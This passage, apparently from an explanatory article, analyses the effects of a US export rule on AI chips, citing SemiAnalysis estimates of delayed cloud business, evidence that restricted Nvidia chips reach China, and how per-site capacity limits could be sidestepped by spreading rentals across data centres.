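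SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the article, puts the value affected in 2026 at about $11 billion or more, based on public trade statistics. AIAIAI.FYI reports a second figure from the firm, $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. The first appears to measure traded hardware and the second cloud business, so adding them would probably count some projects twice. Neither figure shows how much of the lost business was Chinese, which matters because the rule was meant to stop projects like a ByteDance cluster, whereas a Thai hospital losing access to servers would be an unintended harm. Some of the business may return once BIS starts granting licences.

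Halting shipments is a blunt way to comply, but it is safer for manufacturers than trusting operators, at least until operators can show reliable records of their customers' parent companies. Nvidia and Dell do not deal directly with most of the companies that rent their chips, and a mistake about one tenant could cost them twice the value of an order.

SemiAnalysis also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up inside China, over four times the demand of xAI's original Colossus site. Server prices are further evidence that restricted chips are reaching China. Servers that arrived through Indonesia and Malaysia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is far too much for most ordinary machines. Nanos and colleagues also note that China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending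 there. This is weaker evidence, because much of the gap arises from China recording where a product was made while Taiwan records where it was first shipped, and the category includes ordinary servers.

They believe the largest source of these chips is re-export from the United States. If so, neither the check on data-centre tenants nor the new licences for five countries would stop most of the physical smuggling, which was already illegal.

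SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by training their models at home and running them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The way the rule counts capacity makes this fairly easy. A company could rent 700 H100s at each of 20 unconnected data centres, 14,000 chips in all, and stay below the limit at every one. Training a single large model across those sites would be slow and difficult, but running finished models there would not.
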